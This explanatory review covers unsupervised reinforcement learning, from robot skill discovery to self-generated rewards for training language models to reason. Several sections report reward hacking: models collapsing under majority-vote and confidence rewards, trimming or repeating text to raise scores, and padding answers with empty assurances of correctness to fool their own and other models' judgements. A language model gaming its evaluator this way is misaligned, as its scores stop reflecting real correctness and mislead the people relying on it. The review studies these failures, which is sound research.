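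Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments: four with robots that move around, and a kitchen with objects to manipulate. Only METRA discovered ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone. The map can also be used to send the robot to a new goal $g$ without further training, by picking the skill that points from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$. This is generalisation to new goals, but the map encodes only how long it takes to get from one state to another, which is one of many distinctions a robot might need.

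Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the explanation for METRA's success. They point out that METRA's implementation enforces its constraint only on average over the transitions the agent has made, not for every pair of neighbouring states. With this averaged constraint, learning the map is approximately the same as maximising a lower bound on mutual information. The policy's reward is also a mutual-information reward, plus a term that encourages exploration. Their simpler method, based on this analysis, performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. So distance may not be necessary, but the result doesn't support the plain DIAYN reward either, because the exploration term was important.

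### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

By 2021 there were many of these methods, but researchers had tested them on different tasks with different underlying algorithms. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats et al., 2021) introduced a common test, the Unsupervised RL Benchmark. An agent first acts for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then for 100,000 steps with a task reward. There are 12 tasks, four for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The paper calls the second phase "supervised finetuning", but it is still RL, unlike SFT on text.

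Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods that differed only in their intrinsic reward. The best methods reached 40–70% of the score of an ordinary agent trained on the task reward for 2 million steps. When agents received exact coordinates instead of images, an agent that started from random weights was competitive with most of the pretrained ones. Most methods lost 20–50% of their performance when learning from images. Skill-discovery methods did worse overall than those based on curiosity or coverage. In half of the 18 comparisons, longer pretraining brought no improvement or made the agent worse, which Laskin and colleagues considered perhaps the biggest drawback.

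Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, soon raised the score on the image version of the benchmark to 93.6%, from 39.0% for the best method in the original study. Their agent used its exploration to train a world model, a network that predicts the outcomes of actions, and could then practise using the model's predictions.

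| Agent, learning from images | Pretraining without a task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, no world model | No | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2, with a world model | No | 28.2% |
| Disagreement, no world model | Yes | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore, with a world model | Yes | 76.6% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' full method | Yes | 93.6% |

A world model or pretraining alone helped only a little, but combining them produced a large gain. When the task arrived, Rajeswar and colleagues always kept the world model and always discarded the critic, the network that predicts future reward, because it had learned to predict a different reward from the task's. They kept the exploring policy for the walker and the four-legged robot but discarded it for the arm, where a habit of moving far from the start could make the target harder to find. Knowledge of how the world responds to actions therefore transferred more reliably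 than any particular behaviour.

This helps explain the poor results of 2021. Most of what those agents transferred to the new task was tuned to a reward that no longer applied.

Skill discovery has since caught up to some extent. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on contrastive methods, which train a network to match behaviour with the skill that produced it, and cites their state-of-the-art performance on the benchmark. But much of the work in 2025 and 2026 now uses human guidance. That paper adds human feedback, while *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) trains an encoder on reference motions, then combines discovery with imitation. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) describes another approach, LGSD, which turns states into text descriptions and measures the distance between the descriptions. By this measure,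 a robot that stands up from lying down would have moved further than one that shifts its elbow.

These additions address the leaning problem by giving the agent a human idea of which differences matter. *COLLIE* (2026) gives the same reason for using prior knowledge, which is to cut unnecessary exploration. But a skill that matches a human category is then no longer evidence that the agent found the category by exploring.

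Other researchers have dropped the separate phase of free exploration. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns its representation and reusable behaviours while pursuing the game's objective. Wayfarer learns from the experience its choices produce, and the behaviours it learns change the choices available to it.

### Concepts in agents trained by reward

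DIAYN's discriminator sorts states into as many groups as there are skills, and on a simple grid the best skills divide the squares equally. Skills learned this way are not yet concepts, because the reward does not require the states in a group to have anything in common except that the same skill visits them.

A small experiment shows how a reward without labels can produce something closer to a concept. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) gave an agent 27 objects, each known to it only by a number. Every object had a mass, a charge and a size that the agent could not observe, each with three possible values. The agent could choose among six experiments, two for each property, such as hanging the object from a spring or hitting it, and received a reward if it correctly predicted the result. Random guessing would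 be right a third of the time.

The agent's memory was a network of nodes. To make a prediction, it moved from the object's node to one of nine intermediate nodes, which had no meaning at the start, and from there to a prediction. The probability of moving from node $i$ to node $j$ was

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{h_{ij}}{\sum_k h_{ik}}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection. All strengths start at 1, so each intermediate node has a probability of 1/9. If a path earns a reward of 1, each of its connections rises to 2, and the next time the agent meets that object it picks the same intermediate node with a probability of 2/10.

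Over 5 million rounds, the intermediate nodes came to act as labels such as "heavy" or "positively charged". An agent with these labels did much better than chance on generalisation tests, while one that connected objects directly to predictions did not. If an object has stretched the spring a long way, the first agent labels it "heavy", and the same label lets the agent correctly predict what happens when the object is hit. The agent without labels has to learn every combination of object and experiment separately.

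Mass in this world is also an exact natural latent over the results of its two experiments. Either result is enough to determine the mass, and once the mass is known, neither result gives any more information about the other. Ried and colleagues note that each property needs at least two experiments, because with only one the label would just be a copy of the result.

The researchers helped the agent by giving it exactly nine intermediate nodes, one for each value of each property. Early tests suggested that fewer would be a serious obstacle. They also added a "boredom" rule that rejected an experiment on an object if the agent could already predict the result. Without this rule, the agent could have collected reward forever by repeating one correct prediction.

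DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes on its activations, at different layers and points in training, to predict quantities that human players use, such as material balance, king safety and whether a side threatens mate. Many of these became predictable from the activations as training went on. However, probes of this kind could not find concepts that humans lacked.

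In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts by searching AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept directions that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

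This is stronger evidence of a concept than a probe gives, because people could apply what they learned to positions they had not seen. But four players is a very small sample, and comparing scores before and after cannot distinguish learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play.

AlphaZero also had a task. The rules of chess determined who won, and the program trained on that result. Its concepts show that an agent can learn without human examples, but they are not evidence about learning without a task.

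### Language models that act in text worlds

Some agents read about their environment as well as act in it. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses games that come with a written description of who is an enemy and which tools work. These roles change between episodes, so an agent that memorises "attack the shaman" will fail when the shaman is harmless.

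Peng and colleagues' agent converts each character into a learned representation before choosing an action. Training penalises the representation for carrying information about which character it came from and for retaining more of the text than necessary. This should leave something like "enemy", which applies to any character in that role. The researchers report up to 30% better generalisation than earlier methods. The agent received a task reward throughout, and the researchers designed the penalties, so the improvement does not show that reward alone would have produced the concept.

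Other researchers start with a language model and train it to act. In his doctoral thesis, *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Romac (2026) argues that models trained only to imitate text learn passively, while children learn language by using it to get things done. He defines functional grounding as aligning an agent's internal representations with an external environment so that it can predict events, control them and achieve goals. For example, a model may be able to describe a locked door, but a functionally grounded one would also fetch the key before trying to open it.

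Romac's method GLAM trains a language model by RL in a text environment, where it reads a description of its situation and chooses an action. He reports that this significantly improved the model's ability to use language to achieve goals. A later analysis found that the trained model was sensitive to prompt format. A model that can't do a learned task when the format changes has probably learned something narrower than a concept. Training with varied contexts and a contrastive objective made the model more robust.

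GLAM rewards success at a given goal, so it still depends on a set task. Romac's later methods come closer to the original aim of unsupervised RL. One of them, MAGELLAN, is for "autotelic" agents, which generate and choose their own goals. It helps a model choose by estimating its learning progress, which is how much its competence at a goal is changing. Learning progress is zero for goals the model always fails at and for goals it has mastered, while a goal at which its success rate has risen from 30% to 50% is worth more practice. MAGELLAN also uses similarities in meaning between goals, so progress on one goal can inform the estimate for a similar one.

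The SAC-GLAM method relabels failed attempts so that the agent learns more from them. If the goal was to pick up the red key and the agent picked up the blue one, the software can store the attempt as a success at "pick up the blue key". In WorldLLM, a language model writes theories about its environment in plain language and revises them as curiosity-driven exploration produces new evidence. Romac reports that this improved the model's predictions.

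All of these agents start from models pretrained on large amounts of human text. A model that learns to fetch a key before opening a door may have formed a new distinction, or it may have learned when to act on one it already had from pretraining. Better performance at the task fits both explanations. The environments are also small and made of text, and Romac describes functional grounding in the physical and social world as a major remaining challenge.

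## Rewards from the model's own confidence or agreement

Reference answers like those DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero take experts time to write, and unsolved problems have none. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that software can compute from the model's own outputs. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, also see a use for such rewards in training future models whose work people will find hard to judge.

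These rewards are intrinsic, like the curiosity rewards for robots, but they mostly go to outputs the model already favours, not to surprises. They therefore depend on the model being right more often when it is sure.

### Voting on the answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions of the test it is about to take, without the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses. A program extracts the final answer from each and uses the most common one as the label. Researchers call this majority voting, although the most common answer doesn't need more than half the votes. As in the earlier example with 17 × 6, responses that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Half of the responses are used in an ordinary GRPO update, and the process repeats with the updated model.

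TTRL raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised the Qwen model's score from 46.7% to 83.4% and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 48.6% to 63.7%. But the Qwen model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

A model trained with TTRL can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote, even though the vote is the only source of labels. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report that the majority among 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of questions before training. After TTRL, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. He and colleagues say the test was AIME 2024,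 but both trained models' scores match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.

The model can pass the ceiling because TTRL takes a new vote after every update, and because training on one question changes the answers to others. Some rewards are also correct even when the label is wrong. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem whose correct answer is 13 but where the model's most common answer was 4. If eight responses gave 4, 4, 4, 13, 7, 9, 2 and 5, the last four would earn 0, as they would with an answer key, so half the rewards would be correct. But the three 4s would earn 1 and the 13 would earn 0, so the update would still make the model worse on this question.

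### Rewarding confidence

Voting works only when responses end in a short answer that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most computer code. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, instead scores how confident the model was while writing. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary $V$ and the model's distribution for the next token:

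$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Intuitor samples seven responses to a question, scores each by the model's self-certainty, and uses the scores in GRPO in place of rewards from an answer key. Self-certainty is higher when the model's probabilities for the next token are further from uniform. With a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, it is 0 if the model gives each token 25%, 0.43 if the probabilities are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 2.08 if they are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

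Other methods use entropy, which is low when the model is sure of the next token. The usual choices are

$$r_{\text{token}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad r_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The token-level reward uses the whole distribution at each position. The trajectory-level reward is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose, although it is also called "entropy". The probability reward is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities.

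Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school word problems) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

The confidence reward came close to training with correct answers in mathematics and outperformed it in programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole response and not only its final answer. Part of the improvement may come from learning to produce a usable program at all. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote repetitive text and scored 0% on LiveCodeBench before training, and scored 9.9% afterwards.

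A later experiment casts some doubt on the mathematics result. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with Intuitor. The 3B model again improved on MATH-500, from 54.2% to 59.6%, but its GSM8K score fell from 73.3% to 26.6%. Intuitor lowered the GSM8K score at all four sizes.

### Why these rewards sharpen the model

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by sharpening, which means that training moves probability towards outputs the model already favoured. Their main theorem is about majority voting on a single question. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ updates, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise. A full update finds the policy $\pi$ that maximises

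$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

This is the usual RL objective, except that the penalty is for moving away from the current policy and not from the starting model. To solve it, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi_k = Z\,\pi^* e^{-r/\beta}$ into the objective turns it into

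$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then divides all probabilities by $Z$. If $p_k$ is the total share of the majority answer, dividing its new share by the new share of everything else cancels $Z$:

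$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$ and the answer starts with a share of 0.40, one update raises its odds from 0.67 (0.40/0.60) to 1.81, which is a share of 0.64. Two more updates raise the share to 0.83 and then 0.93.

The calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is correct. The table shows the model's accuracy on two questions, one where the majority answer is correct and one where it is wrong and the correct answer starts close behind at 0.35.

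| Full updates | Share of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

With more updates, the majority answer's share approaches 1. The model can still reach that answer by several lines of reasoning, which keep their original proportions relative to each other. A real training step makes only part of a full update, but in the same direction. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 responses per step to make the vote reliable. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% in 10 steps and to 99.8% in 50.

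The theorem assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote, but with only eight responses, an answer with a probability of 0.35 will often beat one with 0.40. The theorem also treats each question separately, although the model uses the same parameters for all of them. He and colleagues sketch a proof for the entropy and probability rewards. They argue more informally for self-certainty, because an improbable response can also have high self-certainty.

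The share keeps growing because each update starts from the current policy. If the penalty always compared the policy with the starting model, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. However, developers use much smaller values of $\beta$. He and colleagues tested 0.005, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about 7 × 10⁸⁶, so the share could get extremely close to 1 even with a fixed reference model. This may be why adding the penalty delayed the failure of majority-vote training by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues instead attribute the weak effect to the reward and the penalty pulling the model back and forth.

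### Rise and collapse

He et al. ran their main experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, using DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, rewarding the majority answer matched or beat rewarding the correct answer on three competition tests. Later, training led to reward hacking. The voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model's sampled answers increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

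To try to prevent this, the researchers varied the sampling randomness, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per question for five different rewards. Performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting, and combining the most stable choices only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Using more responses per question made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass with eight or fewer. A vote over more responses estimates the model's belief more reliably, but it also pushes the model harder towards that belief.

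How the model collapsed depended on the reward formula. The probability reward produced very short answers because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer gets a reward of 0.59 and a 50-token answer gets 0.005. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning.

The two entropy rewards led to repetition instead, because they average entropy over tokens. Suppose a 20-token answer has an average entropy of 0.5, so its reward is −0.5. If the model then repeats a sentence for 80 more tokens, which are easy to predict and have an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to 0.108 and the reward rises to −0.108. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly, without either of these artefacts.

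To find out whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using the trajectory-level reward. Training changed the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer. The two corrections are compatible with sharpening, because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the response with the highest reward, and on these two problems the highest-reward response was usually correct from early on.

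Sharpening on one problem can also help with another. The researchers trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, one problem at a time. In each case, the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training. But these were the same two that training had corrected in the earlier experiment, so they were already good candidates for sharpening. The result therefore doesn't establish how common this kind of transfer is.

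Small training sets avoided collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the reward stopped tracking accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model adjusts its answers to those particular problems and changes little elsewhere. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. GRPO may also limit the damage, since a problem stops affecting the model once all the responses to it agree, which happens soon in a set of 32. Stability on small sets is useful for TTRL because tests are usually small. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 did not cause collapse.

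In a more extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was correct, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up. Since there were almost no correct labels to learn from, the model must have learned something more general, perhaps to finish its reasoning or to give its answer in the expected form.

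### Models that are too weak to vote

To find out whether weaker models can also learn this way, Roy and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes under the same training:

| MATH-500 score | Before training | Correct answers | TTRL | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B parameters | 23.4% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| 1.5B | 3.8% | 57.4% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 59.6% |
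| 7B | 58.2% | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% |

TTRL worked almost as well as training with correct answers for the 7B model, but it made the 0.5B model lose an ability it already had. Early in training, the small model's responses to a question often included no correct answer, so the vote produced a wrong label and training reinforced it. Harder training problems made the decline worse. The same model improved by about 10 points when trained with correct answers, so the decline came from the labels rather than from an inability to learn.

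Much of the 1.5B model's 50-point gain probably came from learning to present its answers properly. Before training, it scored lower on MATH-500 than the 0.5B model but solved 55% of GSM8K problems, so it could evidently already do some mathematics.

Larger models do not always last longer before collapsing. In He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed by step 40. They propose using the time to collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from RL with correct answers. Across seven models from three families, those that lasted longer also gained more, and the test needed less than a fifth of the tokens. He and colleagues define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the correct ones, so measuring it requires an answer key, although they say the test needs none.

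### Gains from random rewards

The experiment with 32 wrong labels raises a problem for this whole line of work. If a model improves after training on wrong labels, an improvement after training on majority labels does not prove that the model learned anything from those labels.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, this raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The review also reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

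A random reward contains no information about correctness, and its updates should roughly cancel over many samples. One explanation for the gain is the clip in GRPO. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a fifth. A token with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so the clip never restrains its growth. Random rewards could therefore strengthen existing habits, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The score would rise if this habit leads to better answers.

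Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The experiments in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems from sources that do not appear in Qwen's published list of training data, which rules out memorised training problems, but a model could still have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open. It also cites evidence that the clip's effect is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family benefit.

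*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the questions as well. The training prompts told the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, but contained random tokens in place of the problem, and coin tosses decided the rewards. In 500 steps, a partly trained OLMo 2 model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The gain was large only when the prompts kept the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these models could have learned mathematics from random tokens, so training must have brought out an ability they already had.

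Given these results, a rise on a benchmark is weak evidence that the reward carried useful information. A fair test needs a comparison model trained on random rewards, models from several families, and problems newer than the models. By this standard, Zuo and colleagues' 15-point gain with Llama on MATH-500 is stronger evidence for majority voting than their 37-point gain with Qwen. Huang and colleagues report that TTRL raised a small Qwen2.5 mathematics model from 3.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. Training with correct answers gave the same score. But that test has 30 problems, so the model went from solving one to solving five.

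### Attempts to prevent collapse

He et al. consider collapse a basic limit of intrinsic rewards. They expect more from external rewards, such as those based on checking a model's arithmetic or its predictions of ordinary text. Several other groups have tried to fix intrinsic rewards in 2026.

Most of the fixes change how votes are counted. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if the agreement is strong, and labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole distribution of answers, because voting reduces dozens of responses to one winner. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when a vote is reliable, which varies by prompt. For confidence rewards, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal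 Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with a series of comparisons between responses, made separately for their most and least certain tokens.

Huang and colleagues' method, FREIA, mixes agreement with exploration. It measures the agreement among the sampled answers as a number $C$ between 0 and 1, and gives each response

$$R = C\, r_{\text{vote}} + (1-C)\tanh(-\log w)$$

where $r_{\text{vote}}$ is the majority-voting reward and $w$ is the weight of the response's answer, which in the simplest version is its share of the votes. When the model mostly agrees with itself, the vote decides the reward. When it does not, rare answers earn more. For the eight responses above (4, 4, 4, 13, 7, 9, 2 and 5), $C$ is only 0.07. The correct answer, 13, would earn 0.90 and each 4 would earn 0.77. This is better than majority voting, but the wrong answers 7, 9, 2 and 5 would earn 0.90 too. The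 formula protects minority answers without knowing which of them deserve it.

FREIA's measured benefit is small. Averaged over six mathematics tests, it brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to 38.5%, compared with 38.1% for TTRL and 38.3% for training with correct answers. A strict threshold for agreement can also let wrong answers through, because a model can give the same wrong answer almost every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round under TTRL and proposes checking answers with an outside tool.

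In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards based on its own evaluation of its answers. After each answer, they prompted the model with "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. With longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, which made "Yes" more likely.

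Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four different models, but the model being trained found phrases that most of them judged favourably. Showing the evaluator the correct answer in a small fraction of the prompts worked better, although the method then needs some labels. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and declined only slightly with 1%.

### Consistent labels without a reward

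A model can also learn from agreement among its own labels without RL. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and then trains the model to predict them with SFT. The model generates the labels itself, so the training uses neither reference answers nor a reward.

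In the version for large datasets, the pretrained model first labels every example. The software then resolves contradictions: if the model has labeled essay A as better than essay B and also B as better than A, the software keeps the more probable of the consistent options. Next it divides the data into several parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other parts and uses this copy to relabel that part, so a label is kept if the copy can predict it from the others. The software then removes contradictions again, merges the new labels and repeats the cycle.

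Requiring a label to fit with the labels of many other examples uses more information than a vote on one question. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory in which ICM, debate between models and related methods all look for answers with a high joint probability under the pretrained model. It reports that such methods have matched SFT on correct labels. The theory implies that these methods rely heavily on pretraining, since the pretrained model determines which sets of labels are probable.

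ICM therefore has a similar weakness to majority voting. A mistake that the model makes consistently is easy to predict from its other mistakes, so the cycle doesn't select against it. ICM also needs the desired concept to be salient, meaning that the model finds it a natural way to sort the examples. Suppose a researcher invented the word "dorrick" for a container that opens only from the inside, then had ICM label several hundred short scenes as "dorrick" or "not dorrick" without giving it the definition. The model might well be able to recognize such containers, but nothing in the scenes or the pretraining data connects them with the word, and many other groupings would be just as consistent. ICM would probably settle on one that the model finds easier to predict, such as containers versus everything else.

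## Rewards from unlabelled text and checkable tasks

An external reward, unlike a reward for confidence or agreement, comes from a source the model does not control, such as a page of text or a program that runs code. He et al. expect external rewards to scale better, because more text gives the model more to predict and a compiler stays equally reliable as the model improves.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the continuation of a text. Three methods from 2025 instead use the continuation to score reasoning that the model writes first.

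### Three ways to score reasoning against text

Take the text "The train left at 9:40. The journey took 35 minutes. It arrived at 10:15." Suppose the software hides "10:15", treated here as one token for simplicity. A model may well get it wrong if it predicts the token immediately, but has a better chance if it writes out the addition first.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced the simplest design, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model receives the text up to the hidden token and writes eight responses, each with reasoning and a prediction. A program gives a reward of 1 to responses that predict "10:15" and 0 to the rest, and GRPO updates the model. A prediction longer than one token also earns the reward if it matches the text exactly and stops where a token ends. Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so Dong and colleagues used a small model to find the positions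 where the next token was uncertain and trained only on those.

Exact matching would be too strict for whole sentences. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RLPT that hides a sentence, such as "It arrived at 10:15." If the model predicts "The train got in at a quarter past ten", a second language model gives a score of 1 if the two sentences mean the same and 0 if they don't. The model often wrote several sentences at once, so the second model receives several sentences of the original and checks whether the prediction matches the beginning of that text. Other RLPT tasks hide a sentence in the middle of a passage and also show the model the text after the gap.

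Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the model for how much its reasoning helps, so it does not have to guess the token at all. After the model writes a thought $c$, the software measures the probability of the true token $x_t$ with and without that thought:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$x_{<t}$ is the text before the token. The second term comes from a running average of recent versions of the model, and this averaged model predicts the token without a thought. Suppose "10:15" has a probability of 0.2 without a thought and 0.5 after the model writes out the addition. The reward is log 0.5 − log 0.2 = log 2.5, or about 0.92. A thought with an arithmetic mistake might lower the probability to 0.1, and the reward would then be log 0.5, or about −0.69. This reward resembles a confidence reward, but it measures confidence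 in the token that the text contains, so the model loses reward when it is confident in a different token.

Like GRPO, RLP compares several thoughts about the same token. If four thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.92, 0.41, 0 and −0.69, with a mean of 0.16. RLP subtracts the mean and multiplies by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of thoughts, which gives advantages of 1.01, 0.33, −0.21 and −1.13. In RPT, the model would learn nothing from the group if no response predicted "10:15".

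Hatamizadeh and colleagues update the no-thought baseline slowly to reduce reward hacking. In the algorithm as they write it, however, the baseline has no effect on training, because it is the same for all thoughts about a given token and subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. If the probability without a thought had been 0.6, all four rewards would have been negative, but the advantages would have been the same. RLP therefore favours the best of the model's thoughts, even when all of them make the prediction worse.

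All three papers report results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects:

| | RPT | RLPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14B Qwen model that had learned to reason from R1's outputs | Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT on instructions | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training text | 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions | Web text, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, plus selected mathematics questions and answers | Academic papers, mathematics textbooks, and questions and answers from web pages |
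| Comparison model | Starting model | Starting model | Starting model after ordinary text prediction on the same data |
| Comparison model's score | 68.9% | 59.7% | 27.8% |
| Score after the training | 71.1% | 64.8% | 34.6% |

### Reasoning or knowledge

The RPT results provide little evidence about knowledge, and part of the improvement came from learning an unfamiliar task. On held-out problems from the same collection, the starting model predicted 41.6% of the uncertain tokens correctly without reasoning, but only 3.3% when it had to reason first. RPT raised accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%, which is 3.5 points above the starting model's accuracy without reasoning. The starting model had not had the extra training on this kind of text.

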